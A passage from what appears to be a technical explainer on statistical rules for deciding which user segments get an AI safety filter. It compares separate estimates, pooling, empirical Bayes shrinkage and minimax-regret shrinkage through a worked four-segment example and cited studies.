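Over 100 samples, the methods it selected had an average error of 1.54 points, compared with 2.51 for separate estimates. Fitting on half the sample and checking on the other half selected methods that were about as good. But this split overstated the chosen method's error by a factor of 2.6, and the uncorrected score overstated it by a factor of 4. The corrected score was only 7% too high. That difference matters to a developer deciding whether its estimates are good enough to use.

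The best method on PRISM differed from the best method with phi-4. Taxonomy smoothing reduced the error from 2.25 to 1.94 when the only outside information was an automated grader's score. But after the researchers added features such as response length and whether the user had preferred the response to the alternatives, taxonomy smoothing raised the error from 1.53 to 1.72. A developer would therefore benefit from comparing the methods on its own data.

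In PRISM, the segments with the least precise estimates also tended to have the lowest satisfaction. This goes against the assumption behind the Fay-Herriot weights that a segment's precision is unrelated to its true value. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) examines what to do when the two are related. D could be such a case, because a classifier may work badly in a language for the same reason that the developer has few test conversations in it. A pooled value that depends mostly on A and B would then be too optimistic for D.

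### Better estimates and worse decisions

A developer choosing where to apply a filter needs the sign of each effect, and a method that reduces squared error doesn't necessarily get more signs right. Shrinkage changes a decision only when it moves an estimate across zero. The shrunk estimate is zero or more exactly when

Own estimate ≥ −(σ²/τ²) × pooled value

So shrinkage is equivalent to using the CES rule with a different cut-off in each segment. If the pooled value is zero, every cut-off is zero and no decision changes, even if shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate. In the example, with τ = 1 and the other results unchanged, C gets the filter unless its estimate is below −0.9, and D unless its estimate is below −3.2.

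The lower cut-off in D is an advantage if the filter helps there and a disadvantage if it doesn't. In the less favourable of the two earlier scenarios, the true effects are +2.0 in A, +1.4 in B, −0.5 in C and −1.0 in D. Shrinkage with τ = 1 then reduces the typical error of D's estimate from 2.0 to 1.7, but raises the probability of wrongly applying the filter there from 31% to 83%. This happens because the separate estimates are often far too low, which adds to their squared error but still leads to the right decision, while the shrunk estimates are closer to the truth but usually positive.

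The regret of each rule in both scenarios, in points per 100 conversations, is as follows.

| Rule | C +0.5, D +1.0 | C −0.5, D −1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CES | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Shrinkage, τ = 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Shrinkage, τ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Pooling, weighted by precision | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Pooling, plain average | 0.03 | 0.42 |

Shrinkage with either value of τ is much safer than the plain average when the filter harms C and D, largely because it almost never withholds the filter from A and B. Compared with the CES rule, shrinkage with τ = 1 has about 0.06 points less regret in the first scenario and about 0.08 points more in the second. If these were the only possible scenarios, it would have the lower average regret as long as the first had a probability above 60%.

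Shrinkage is therefore well justified if the model behind it is roughly right. If D's true effect comes from a normal distribution with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 1, shrinkage cuts the average loss in D from 0.25 to 0.08 points per 100 conversations. Applying the filter in D without looking at its results would also lose about 0.08, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the pooled value.

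A small example in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) unintentionally shows the danger of letting prior assumptions determine the result. Two models answer three sets of questions and get the same scores except on the smallest set, where model A gets 100 of 200 right and model B gets 115. An ordinary 95% interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero. A hierarchical model gives an interval that excludes zero and favours B, which is correct in the simulation. But the prior puts A's accuracy at about 50% and B's at 52.5%, with as much weight as 4,000 questions on each set. If both models had the 50% prior, the interval would include zero again.

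The Facebook experiments provide some evidence about actual decisions, although these were about which product changes to launch, and the outcome was the number of posts. When Coey and Cunningham picked the experiments with the highest estimated effects, James-Stein did about as well as the original estimates despite its 32% lower prediction error, because it ranked the experiments in almost the same order. A method that also used 23 other measurements, such as likes and comments, did much better. Launching every change with a positive estimate produced a combined gain of 15.7% with that method and 11.2% with the original estimates. Using the extra measurements could change the order of the experiments and the signs of their estimates, which shrinking all the estimates by nearly the same proportion could not do.

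A more cautious developer might withhold the filter only where a confidence interval lies entirely below zero, but intervals around shrunk estimates can be much too narrow for this rule. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, simulated school test results for small groups of students in different American states. When the states resembled one another, a standard hierarchical model had less than half the typical error of their more flexible method, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 72% of the time. This fell to 50% when the states differed more. The flexible method's intervals contained the true value 93% of the time in both cases.

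Intervals with the right coverage on average may still have too little for a particular segment. Fogliato and colleagues warn that their intervals guarantee 95% coverage only on average across subgroups, and that someone interested in just a few subgroups shouldn't choose a method by its average error. In the less favourable scenario above, the 95% interval for D with τ = 1 contains the true effect of −1.0 about 78% of the time.

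## Choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case regret

Empirical Bayes weights depend on a model of how the filter's true effects vary across segments, and a developer with only four segments can hardly check such a model. The developer may find it easier to assume a limit on the variation, for example that no segment's effect is more than half a point from the average. The minimax-regret criterion requires only this limit. The developer picks the decision rule whose largest regret, over all effects within the limit, is smallest.

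Opocher describes worst-case regret in terms of compensation that a developer would pay for wrong decisions. For each wrong decision, the developer would pay an amount equal to the size of the filter's effect on each conversation involved. Worst-case regret is the largest average bill the developer could face over repeated tests. Under the CES rule, with no limit on how much segments differ, that bill is 0.133 points per 100 conversations.

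### Why not maximise worst-case welfare?

A developer could instead choose the rule with the best worst-case welfare, a criterion known as maximin. This criterion usually makes the test pointless, though it may sound more natural for a safety decision. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that under a mild condition, keeping the status quo is maximin-optimal regardless of the data.

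Suppose the outcome without the filter scores zero. A developer that never applies the filter then always gets zero. Under any other rule, it would sometimes apply a harmful filter, because a harmful filter can do well in a noisy test, so its worst-case welfare would be below zero. A developer that maximizes worst-case welfare would therefore withhold the filter even in A, where the estimate is four standard errors above zero, and a larger test would not change that decision. The decision also depends on which option counts as the status quo. If the filter were already running everywhere and the developer scored that outcome as zero, by the same reasoning it would never switch the filter off.

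Maximin is no more useful when the outcomes with and without the treatment are both uncertain. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023) point out in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* that if every conversation might go as badly as possible either way, all rules have the same worst-case welfare, so maximin gives no basis for choosing between them.

Regret avoids both problems because it counts only losses that a better choice would have prevented. If every conversation goes equally badly with or without the filter, regret is zero. If the filter would have helped by five points, a developer that never applies it has a regret of five points.

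Minimax regret has a similar weakness if the developer isn't interested in averages. Guggenberger and colleagues replace the average outcome with a quantile, such as the level that only the worst 5% of outcomes fall below. They find that with outcomes between 0 and 1 and a fixed number of treated and untreated cases, every rule has a maximum regret of 1, so every rule is optimal by this criterion. A developer worried mainly about its most harmful conversations would therefore do better to give those conversations more points on its scale and keep the average.

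### Very similar and very different segments

In the 2012 paper on covariates, Stoye assumed a limit on how much a characteristic can change outcomes. Ishihara and Kurisu report that the CES rule still has the smallest worst-case regret if the limit allows large differences between segments, and that the pooling rule does if it allows only small ones. They add that the exact rule for limits in between is unknown.

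The four-segment example shows why the CES rule still has the smallest worst-case regret when the limit on how far segments can deviate from the average is loose. The argument for the rule relied on an imagined opponent who tosses a separate coin for each segment and sets its effect to +0.75σ or −0.75σ. Across the 16 possible combinations, the largest deviation from the average is about 1.52 points, which occurs for D when its effect has the opposite sign from the other three. If the developer considers deviations that large possible, the opponent can still use every combination, and no rule can guarantee regret below 0.133. A tighter limit rules out some combinations, and the developer can then do better by using the results for A and B when it decides about D.

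At the other extreme, if the developer is certain that the filter has the same effect everywhere, the largest regret is 0.113 for the CES rule, 0.101 for the plain average and 0.060 for the precision-weighted average.

Stoye's limit applies separately to outcomes with the treatment and outcomes without it. This is rather restrictive for a safety filter, because conversations about health may go wrong far more often than conversations about coding even if the filter changes both rates by the same amount. Ishihara and Kurisu apply a limit only to the treatment's effect.

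### How Ishihara and Kurisu choose the weights

Their assumption is that every segment's true effect lies within a distance κ, the dispersion bound, of the plain average of the true effects. The developer applies the filter in a segment if

w × (own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average of all estimates) ≥ 0

Each segment can have its own weight w. Setting every weight to 1 gives the CES rule, and setting every weight to 0 gives the pooling rule.

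Ideally the developer would choose the set of weights with the smallest maximum regret. With many segments this is hard to compute, because each segment's effect also changes the average used for all the others. Ishihara and Kurisu instead derive an upper bound on maximum regret that the developer can minimise one segment at a time.

They begin with the noise in the weighted average. If K is the number of segments and s₀ is the standard error of the plain average, the variance is

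s² = [w² + 2w(1 − w)/K] × σ² + (1 − w)² × s₀²

The term with K in it appears because the segment's own estimate is also part of the average.

Shrinkage also introduces bias. Suppose the filter's true effect θ in the segment is positive. At worst, the average of the true effects is κ lower, so the weighted average is too low by (1 − w)κ. The probability that it comes out negative, and the developer wrongly withholds the filter, is then at most

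Φ( [(1 − w)κ − θ] / s )

The same holds, with the signs reversed, for a negative effect.

Regret in the segment is this probability times θ, and the developer doesn't know θ, so it looks for the value that makes the product largest. It helps to measure both the effect and the bias in units of s, writing t for θ/s and a for (1 − w)κ/s. The product becomes s × tΦ(a − t), and its maximum is s × η(a), where

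η(a) = the largest value of tΦ(a − t) over all t ≥ 0

Without bias, η(0) is about 0.17, the constant in the CES rule's ceiling. A bias of half a standard deviation raises η to 0.31, and a bias of a full standard deviation raises it to 0.51.

Adding the segments together, each multiplied by its share of traffic, gives

Largest regret ≤ sum over segments of p × s × η( (1 − w)κ / s )

Each term contains only one segment's weight, so the developer can minimise the terms separately. Here is the calculation for D with κ = 0.5.

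| Weight on D's own estimate | Noise (s) | Largest bias | Bound on regret within D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (CES) | 2.00 | 0 | 0.340 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.276 |
| 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.253 |
| 0 (pooling) | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.260 |

The best weight is about 0.15. The exact value matters little, since any weight between 0 and 0.3 keeps the bound at or below 0.26. The developer also makes the same decision about D at any of these weights, because the weighted average turns negative only when the weight exceeds one third.

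### When a segment should keep its own estimate

Once κ reaches about 0.75 × (1 − 1/K) × σ, the best weight is exactly 1, so the developer bases the decision for a segment only on that segment's result. Ishihara and Kurisu prove that this threshold is about 0.75σ when there are many segments.

The number 0.75 comes from the CES rule's worst case. With many segments, the average measures the filter's overall effect with almost no noise. But if κ is above 0.75σ, a segment with an effect of +0.75σ can belong to a population whose average effect is zero or negative. Moving the segment's estimate towards that average would not help the developer get the sign right.

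With four segments, the threshold is 0.56σ, which is 0.28 in A, 0.34 in B, 0.56 in C and 1.13 in D. A developer that allows deviations of half a point would therefore leave A and B unadjusted, adjust C slightly and rely mostly on the average for D.

### The weights in the example

The table gives the weights and the resulting decisions for three values of κ. It also compares the bound for the shrinkage rule with the largest regret of the two simpler rules over the same range of effects.

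| κ | Weights in A, B, C, D | Filter applied in | CES, largest regret | Shrinkage, upper bound | Pooling, largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95, 0.85, 0.44, 0 | A, B, C, D | 0.128 | 0.110 | 0.132 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.88, 0.15 | A, B, D | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.252 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0.80 | A, B | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.502 |

At κ = 0.5 the adjusted estimates are −0.29 in C and +0.28 in D, so the developer applies the filter in D but not in C, as it did under empirical Bayes for some values of τ. It applies the filter everywhere if κ is below about 0.32, and only in A and B if κ is above about 0.66.

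At κ = 0.5, the regret guarantee is only about 6% lower than under the CES rule, falling from 0.131 to 0.124. The improvement is small because D, which has the most to gain from shrinkage, has only a tenth of the traffic, while A and B, which have 70%, already have good estimates. The improvement over the pooling rule is much larger, because pooling can lead to the wrong decision for every segment, including A and B.

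The rule also shrinks estimates much less than empirical Bayes does. Limiting deviations to one point (κ = 1) is a stronger assumption than τ = 1, under which about a third of segments would lie more than a point from the pooled value. Yet D's own estimate gets a weight of 0.80 with κ = 1 and only 0.20 with τ = 1. The minimax weight guards against the case in which the filter's effect in D is modest and the pooled value is off by the full κ, whereas an empirical Bayes weight minimises average error.

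In the two scenarios used earlier, where the filter either helps or harms both C and D, the weights for κ = 0.5 give regrets of 0.04 and 0.10. These are close to the regrets for empirical Bayes with τ = 2, even though neither scenario satisfies the assumption that effects lie within half a point of their average.

### When shrinkage is certain to beat CES and pooling

Because the developer minimises a bound on the maximum regret rather than the maximum regret itself, the shrinkage rule could have a larger maximum regret than the simpler rules. Ishihara and Kurisu prove two theorems about when it does not. Both theorems assume that the true effects respect κ, although Ishihara and Kurisu find that moderate mistakes in κ do limited damage.

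Theorem 1 compares shrinkage with the CES rule. The shrinkage rule's maximum regret is no larger if

(largest σ) − (smallest σ) ≤ 1.33 × κ

This always holds when the standard errors are equal. The condition is needed because the CES rule's worst case requires an effect of 0.75σ in every segment. If the standard errors differ widely and κ is small, those effects are too far apart to occur together, so the CES rule does better than its ceiling. Shrinkage may also do better than its bound, but the proof does not account for that.

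In the example, the standard errors range from 0.5 to 2.0, so the condition requires κ to be at least 1.13, where D's weight reaches 1 and the shrinkage rule becomes the CES rule. The condition fails at κ = 0.5, so the developer has to compare 0.124 with 0.131 directly to see that shrinkage still has the better guarantee.

Theorem 2 compares the maximum regret of the shrinkage and pooling rules when the number of segments is even. The shrinkage rule's maximum regret is at most twice the pooling rule's, and the upper limit on this ratio approaches one as κ approaches zero. Shrinkage is certain to have the lower maximum regret once κ reaches 0.68 times the traffic-weighted average of the standard errors, which is 0.53 in the example. Its advantage has no upper limit, because the pooling rule's maximum regret keeps growing with κ.

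If all standard errors are equal, the two theorems together prove that shrinkage is strictly better than both rivals when

0.68σ < κ < 0.75 × (1 − 1/K) × σ

This range is empty with fewer than 11 segments. As the number of segments grows, Ishihara and Kurisu can lower the left-hand side, and the range widens to between 0.34σ and 0.75σ.

A simple case shows that the lower limit of 0.34σ applies to any even number of segments. Suppose the filter's effect is +κ in half of them and −κ in the other half. The true average is zero, so the pooled estimate is as likely to be positive as negative, and each segment has an even chance of getting the wrong decision. The pooling rule's regret is therefore κ/2. The shrinkage rule's regret is never above 0.17σ, so shrinkage is better than pooling whenever κ exceeds 0.34σ. With four segments and equal standard errors, shrinkage beats both other rules when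 κ is between 0.34σ and 0.56σ.

Ishihara and Kurisu also calculated maximum regret numerically for two segments, with equal and unequal standard errors and shares of traffic. Shrinkage never had higher maximum regret than the CES rule, and the two were equal for large κ. The pooling rule had lower maximum regret than shrinkage for some values of κ.

### Minimising a bound instead of regret itself

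This rule minimizes an upper bound on regret, so the regret itself may not be the smallest possible. In the two-segment calculations, Ishihara and Kurisu found that weights computed with a κ 20% too small had a lower maximum regret than weights computed with the correct κ. They conclude that their method may put too much weight on each segment's own estimate in some settings.

For a single segment, though, the bound can be exact. In D, with κ = 0.5, suppose a coin toss decides between two sets of true effects. In one set the effect is +0.72 in D and slightly positive elsewhere (+0.03 in A, +0.04 in B and +0.11 in C), and in the other all the signs are reversed. D's effect is half a point from the average in both. No rule can then have an average regret within D below 0.253, however it combines the four estimates. That equals the bound at a weight of 0.15, so a developer deciding only about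 D could not get a lower worst-case regret with any other rule.

The bound can exceed the true maximum regret because it adds together each segment's worst case, and the effects that are worst for D need not be worst for A. In the example, effects of −0.38 in A and B and +0.62 in C and D satisfy κ = 0.5 and give the shrinkage rule a regret of 0.122, close to the bound of 0.124. The bound is therefore nearly exact for these weights, although other weights might have a smaller maximum regret.

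Ishihara and Kitagawa (2026), in *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice*, note that deciding for one population is much simpler than finding a rule for every group at once. Their planner has trial results from several places and must decide about another place with no trial of its own. They consider only rules based on the sign of a weighted sum of the results, and work out the weights with the smallest worst-case regret. If the planner instead uses the estimate with the smallest worst-case squared error, the worst-case regret is larger by at most a constant factor, however many trials there are. This limits how much a developer in this setting can lose by aiming for accurate estimates instead of good decisions.

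A developer that decides one segment at a time can also use more detailed knowledge than a single κ captures. Montiel Olea and colleagues derive exact weights for a planner who sets a limit on how far each other place's effect may differ from the effect in the place of interest. A place's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its estimate and falls linearly to zero as its limit grows.

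Suppose the developer believes that the filter's effect in D is within 0.5 points of its effect in health (B) and within 1.0 point of its effects in coding and fiction. When deciding about D, the developer should give B's estimate about 2.6 times the weight of D's own and ignore A and C. A has the most precise estimate, but the effect in A may differ too much from the effect in D for that estimate to reduce the worst-case regret. The weighted sum is positive, so D gets the filter, and the largest regret within D is 0.22, compared with 0.34 under the CES rule.

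*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) gives minimax-regret rules for a broader class of single yes-or-no decisions, and suggests applying them to each group's data separately when the overall policy is unrestricted. Montiel Olea and colleagues warn that finding a minimax solution can be computationally intractable in general. For problems without a formula, researchers have started to approximate the solution by computer. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) uses a learning algorithm called Hedge to find a nearly optimal rule, and checks it on a one-treatment problem whose exact solution is known.

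*On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) treats the problem as a game in which the planner and the opponent repeatedly respond to each other's past choices. It also shows how to extend a rule found for good-or-bad outcomes to outcomes scored from 0 to 1 without losing its optimality. This could be useful for AI evaluations, where graders often give partial scores.

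### Planning for effects that the test has ruled out

The objection that minimax worst cases are implausible applies to this rule too, because the developer's weights protect against effects that its own test makes very unlikely. In one set of effects that nearly attains the bound at κ = 0.5, the filter does harm in coding and health. But A's estimate is 4.8 standard errors above the assumed effect of −0.38, and B's is 3.0 above it. Reversing all the signs produces the same regret, but A's estimate is still 3.2 standard errors from the assumed effect.

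Defenders can answer that the developer chooses the rule before it sees the results, when those effects are still possible. Fixing the rule in advance also stops the developer from picking whichever assumptions support the decision it already wanted. Opocher accepts that assuming so little leads to implausible worst cases, and suggests as a compromise that the planner recalculate the worst case using only the possibilities that remain after the data come in. This would mix minimax and Bayesian reasoning, and the original guarantee might no longer hold.

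The compromise would change the decision about C. If κ is 0.5, no effect is more than half a point from the average, so no two effects are more than one point apart. The filter can then be harmful in C only if its effect in A is below +1.0, which is two standard errors under A's estimate. A developer that believes κ is 0.5 should therefore be fairly confident that the filter helps in C. Under the minimax weights, it would still withhold the filter there, because C's own estimate gets a weight of 0.88 however strong the result in A is.

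A developer that still wants to withhold the filter from C probably doesn't believe the effects are so close together. The estimates for A and C differ by 2.4 points. Noise could account for much of that, but the difference is also some evidence that κ should be larger. With κ = 1, the effects could differ by up to two points, and A's result would no longer imply that the filter helps in C.

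## How much the segments really differ

The CES rule requires no assumption about how much the filter's effects vary between segments, while pooling is safe only if the effects are nearly equal. Shrinkage falls between the two, but the developer has to supply a value for the between-segment spread τ or the dispersion bound κ. In the example, that value determines whether segments C and D get the filter.

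| Filter applied in | Empirical Bayes | Minimax-regret shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | τ below 1.46 | κ below 0.32 |
| A, B, D | τ from 1.46 to 1.77 | κ from 0.32 to 0.66 |
| A, B | τ above 1.77 | κ above 0.66 |

### A typical spread is not a worst case

τ is the typical distance of a segment from the pooled value, and κ is the largest distance allowed. A developer that sets τ to one point therefore applies the filter to every segment, while one that sets κ to one point withholds it from C and D.

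Segment D's own estimate gets a weight of 0.2 with τ = 1 and 0.8 with κ = 1, and each weight is better by its own criterion. If τ is 1, the expected squared error is about 0.8 at the lower weight and 2.6 at the higher one. But if D may lie a full point from the average, in whichever direction is worse, the bound on regret within D is 0.41 at the lower weight and 0.34 at the higher one.

The typical spread τ is hard to translate into the bound κ. If τ is 1, there is about a 61% chance that at least one of four segments lies more than a point from their average. For the bound to hold 95% of the time, κ would have to be about 2.1. But at that value the shrinkage rule leaves every segment's estimate unchanged, which makes it the same as the CES rule. A developer that expects a typical spread of one point and also wants a safe bound therefore loses all the benefit of shrinkage.

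### Estimating τ from four segments

Four segments contain very little information about τ. In the example, maximum likelihood gives a τ of about 0.4. Another common method, which picks the τ that makes the observed scatter equal its expected value, gives 0.9. A 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to about 5.2, which covers every row of the table above.

More test conversations would help only up to a point. Even if the developer knew all four true effects exactly, it would be estimating the distribution's spread from only four draws. The 95% interval would still run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimated spread.

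Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when asking whether a drug works equally well in different groups of patients. In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) note that a characteristic such as region typically divides patients into only two to five groups, too few to determine τ. They therefore give τ a prior distribution with scale φ, then update it with the data.

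The choice of φ can greatly change a segment's estimated effect. In a lymphoma trial with 1,202 patients, the new drug reduced the rate of progression or death by about a third overall. But in the patients with the best prognosis, the rate was 17% higher on the new drug, based on only 40 events. After shrinkage, the estimate for this group showed a benefit under every φ the researchers tried, with a reduction of 11% under the weakest assumption and 28% under the strongest. The true effect in this group is unknown, so we cannot tell from the trial which estimate is closest.

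### Why the data cannot set κ

The best evidence that a developer can't avoid choosing κ by estimating it too comes from a related problem. Armstrong and Kolesár (2017), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness*, study confidence intervals for a treatment's average effect when the treated and untreated people differ. They assume a limit on how quickly average outcomes can change as people's characteristics change. This limit plays the same role as κ, and their intervals are wide enough for the worst case it allows.

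When outcomes in fact change very little, estimating the limit from the data can shorten such an interval only by a limited amount. Armstrong and Kolesár prove that a 95% interval that keeps its coverage in every permitted case can be at most about 28% shorter on average, even when outcomes are perfectly smooth. In their application to a job-training programme, the possible reduction was under 3%. If a method shortens the interval by more, the interval must contain the true value less than 95% of the time in some other permitted case. Their earlier paper, *Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (2015), draws the same conclusion for a broad class of problems.

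The proof requires the set of permitted cases to be symmetric (reversing all the signs gives another permitted case) and convex (mixtures of permitted cases are also permitted). The effects allowed by κ satisfy both conditions. The theorem is about intervals and does not directly cover decisions about whom to treat, but Ishihara and Kurisu cite it as a reason to examine what happens when a planner picks the wrong κ.

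The four-segment example suggests why a κ estimated from the data would be unsafe for decisions too. Suppose the true effects are +2.0, +1.4, −0.5 and −1.0, so the largest distance from the average is about 1.5. A standard test of whether the segments differ would miss the differences in about 45% of experiments. A developer that pooled the segments whenever the test detected no difference would then apply a harmful filter in C and D.

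Armstrong and Kolesár recommend using knowledge of the particular problem to set the limit, and reporting results for a range of plausible values. The table at the start of this section reports such a range for the filter. It shows that the disagreement is only about C and D, and which values of κ colleagues would have to defend to change the decision.

### The job-training application

Ishihara and Kurisu applied their rule to data from the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, a randomised trial of an American training programme. The outcome was earnings over the 30 months after assignment, from which they subtracted a cost of $774 per person. They divided applicants into 24 subgroups by race, sex, marital status and whether they had worked for at least 12 weeks in the previous year.

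The estimated net benefits varied widely across the 24 subgroups, but none was statistically significant. Their average was about $541, so the pooling rule assigns everyone to training. The CES rule excludes the subgroups with negative estimates. The shrinkage rule includes some of those subgroups when κ is $500, but makes the same decisions as the CES rule for all 24 when κ is $1,000.

The change occurs because a segment keeps its own estimate in full when κ exceeds roughly 0.75σ, where σ is the estimate's standard error. At κ = $1,000, every subgroup with a standard error below about $1,300 keeps its estimate. Estimates with larger standard errors still move towards the average, but none moves far enough to cross zero.

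To check whether $500 was realistic, Ishihara and Kurisu calculated how much the estimates would spread from noise alone if every subgroup had the same true effect. The median gap between the highest and lowest estimates in that calculation was about $10,000. The actual gap was $7,489, so the data could not rule out any κ, however small. The data also could not establish that the subgroups were alike, because this much noise would make differences of $1,000 hard to detect. The application shows that κ changes decisions, but it cannot show that the changed decisions were better, because nobody knows which subgroups benefited.

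The same check on the filter is only slightly more informative. If the filter's effect were identical in all four segments, about 11% of tests would still produce estimates at least this scattered relative to their standard errors.

### What a wrong κ costs

Because the developer has to guess, it matters how the rule performs when the guess is wrong. Let κ be the true bound and κ′ the one the developer uses. Ishihara and Kurisu's Theorem 3 compares the shrinkage rule with the CES rule. If the standard errors differ by no more than 1.33κ, then

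Maximum regret of shrinkage ≤ maximum regret of CES × [1 + H × (κ − κ′)/κ′]

when κ′ is too small. H depends on how much bias the weights accept relative to noise, and is never above 2. If κ′ is 20% too small, for example, the maximum regret is at most 50% higher than under the CES rule. When κ′ is equal to κ or larger, the bracket equals 1 and the shrinkage rule is no worse than the CES rule. Setting κ too high only moves the developer towards deciding each segment separately.

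Theorem 4 compares shrinkage with pooling for an even number of segments. When κ′ is at least as large as κ, shrinkage is still guaranteed to beat pooling once κ reaches the threshold in Theorem 2. When κ′ is smaller than κ, the bound on the ratio of the two rules' maximum regrets is the bound for a correct κ multiplied by the bracketed factor from Theorem 3.

They also calculated maximum regret numerically with κ′ set 20% too high and 20% too low. The shrinkage rule did at least as well as the CES rule in every setting, even when κ′ was too low. These calculations covered only two segments, with standard errors that were equal or in a ratio of 5 to 3, so they are weak evidence about larger errors in κ′ or segments whose standard errors differ more.

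A developer can calculate the loss from a larger mistake directly. For example, using κ′ = 0.5 for the filter gives D's own estimate a weight of only 0.15.

| True κ | Shrinkage with κ′ = 0.5, upper bound | CES, largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.124 | 0.131 |
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.133 |

If the true bound is twice the assumed one, the guarantee is about 8% worse than under the CES rule. If it is four times the assumed one, the guarantee is 50% worse, and nearly all of the increase comes from D. Theorem 3's limit in that last case is a sixfold increase, which is very loose. However, the guarantee can worsen without limit as κ grows, because the pooled value can be arbitrarily wrong for D.

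### One segment that truly differs

Shrinkage is most dangerous when the filter works well almost everywhere but fails in one segment with little data. The other segments then have similar results, which makes pooling look safe. Suppose the true effect is +1.5 in A, B and C, and −3 in D. The probability of wrongly applying the filter in D is as follows.

| Rule | Probability of applying the filter in D |
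|---|---|
| CES | 7% |
| Minimax-regret shrinkage, κ = 0.5 | 43% |
| Empirical Bayes, τ = 1 | 68% |
| Pooling, plain average | 74% |
| Pooling, weighted by precision | over 99% |

The simulated school tests in Yavuz and Kaplan include several groups of this kind. Their standard hierarchical model used one spread for all differences between states, and it let states differ in overall level but not in the gaps between groups of students. Its 95% intervals contained the true average only 2% of the time for Asian students in Alaska, with about 26 in each sample, and never for American Indian and Alaska Native students in South Carolina.

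Yavuz and Kaplan's alternative estimates a separate spread for each part of the model, so one gap between groups can vary across states even if others do not. In the Alaskan group, coverage rose to 95% and the typical error fell from 18.6 points to 6.8. But in groups with three or fewer sampled students, the typical error was 22.3 points, compared with 8.5 for the standard model. Heavy pooling worked well in those groups because their true averages happened to lie near the overall average. The more flexible model therefore helps most when a segment has enough data to show that it is different.

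Wolbers and colleagues tested how well shrinkage finds a subgroup in which a drug doesn't work. In their first set of simulations, each trial had 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. The drug had no effect in one subgroup, which contained 30% of patients, and worked in all the others. They counted how often each method gave that subgroup the least favourable estimate.

Separate estimates identified the target subgroup in 51% of trials and the shrinkage methods in 63% to 67%, probably because shrinkage pulled in the extreme results of smaller subgroups, which otherwise looked worst by chance. In a second set of trials, with 500 patients and 15 subgroups, separate estimates found the subgroup with almost no benefit 70% of the time. Shrinkage within one characteristic at a time found it 77% to 79% of the time, and a model of all the characteristics together 89% to 90%. Most of this last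 improvement came from adjusting for other differences between patients rather than from stronger shrinkage, since the simpler shrinkage models reached 87% to 89% with the same adjustment.

These results are encouraging for a developer looking for a segment to investigate, but less so for one deciding whether to apply a filter. The shrinkage methods were better at finding the failing subgroup, but they overestimated how well the drug worked in it. In the first set, the average shrunk estimate was that the drug reduced the rate of disease progression or death in that subgroup by between 9% and 21%, when the true reduction was zero. The 95% intervals contained the true value 73% to 93% of the time. Shrinkage would also hide a failure in D more easily, because D has a tenth of the traffic and by far the noisiest estimate, whereas the failing subgroups held 30% and about half of the patients.

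### Protecting a segment that differs

One remedy is to limit how far shrinkage can move an estimate. Empirical Bayes with a fixed τ moves an estimate in proportion to its distance from the pooled value, so the most unusual segments move furthest. If D's estimate had been −8 instead of −1, shrinkage with τ = 1 would have moved it to −1.3, even though −8 is four standard errors below zero.

Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, study soft thresholding, a way to combine a noisy but unbiased estimate with a more precise one that may be biased by an unknown amount. When the two are close, the method uses the precise estimate. Otherwise, it moves the noisy estimate towards the precise one by only a fixed number of standard errors of their difference.

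The researchers choose the fixed number to minimise what they call adaptation regret, the largest percentage by which a method's expected squared error can exceed that of an ideal method whose user knows the limit on the bias. This differs from the regret of a decision rule. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026) extends the criterion to combinations in which every estimate may be biased.

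One example applies the method to two estimates of how newspapers affect voter turnout. The best move was 0.64 standard errors, and the squared error was never more than 46% above the ideal. Using the precise estimate unless a conventional test rejected it could produce a squared error 118% above the ideal. The test often missed biases large enough to matter, and switching abruptly between the two estimates added noise. If a researcher instead assumed a limit on the bias and the true bias exceeded it, the error could grow without bound.

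For the filter, the precise estimate would be the precision-weighted average, +1.40. Its precision relative to C's and D's own estimates is higher than the precise newspaper estimate's was relative to the noisy one, so C's and D's estimates should move towards it by more than 0.64. Even a move of 0.64 raises C to +0.2 and D to +0.3, so the developer would apply the filter in both. If D's estimate were −8, though, it would rise only to −6.7, and the developer would withhold the filter there with some confidence. The method minimises squared error, so it does not guarantee anything about the regret of these decisions.

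Heavy-tailed priors work in a similar way. A normal distribution of true effects makes very unusual segments almost impossible, so the model treats much of an extreme result as noise. A heavy-tailed distribution keeps most segments close to the pooled value but allows a few large exceptions. Wolbers and colleagues used one, the regularised horseshoe, in their models of all characteristics together. In the first simulations, it identified the failing subgroup 65% of the time, compared with 62% for a normal prior, and its intervals were more reliable. The gain is modest, and a heavy-tailed prior doesn't help identify a segment whose own estimate is too noisy to stand out.

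A developer can also shrink each segment's estimate towards a better value than the average. Ishihara and Kurisu describe a version of their rule that uses a prediction from a regression on the segments' characteristics. κ then limits only the part of each effect that the regression does not explain, so a smaller κ may be defensible. They derive the weights for this version but do not compare its maximum regret with that of the other rules.

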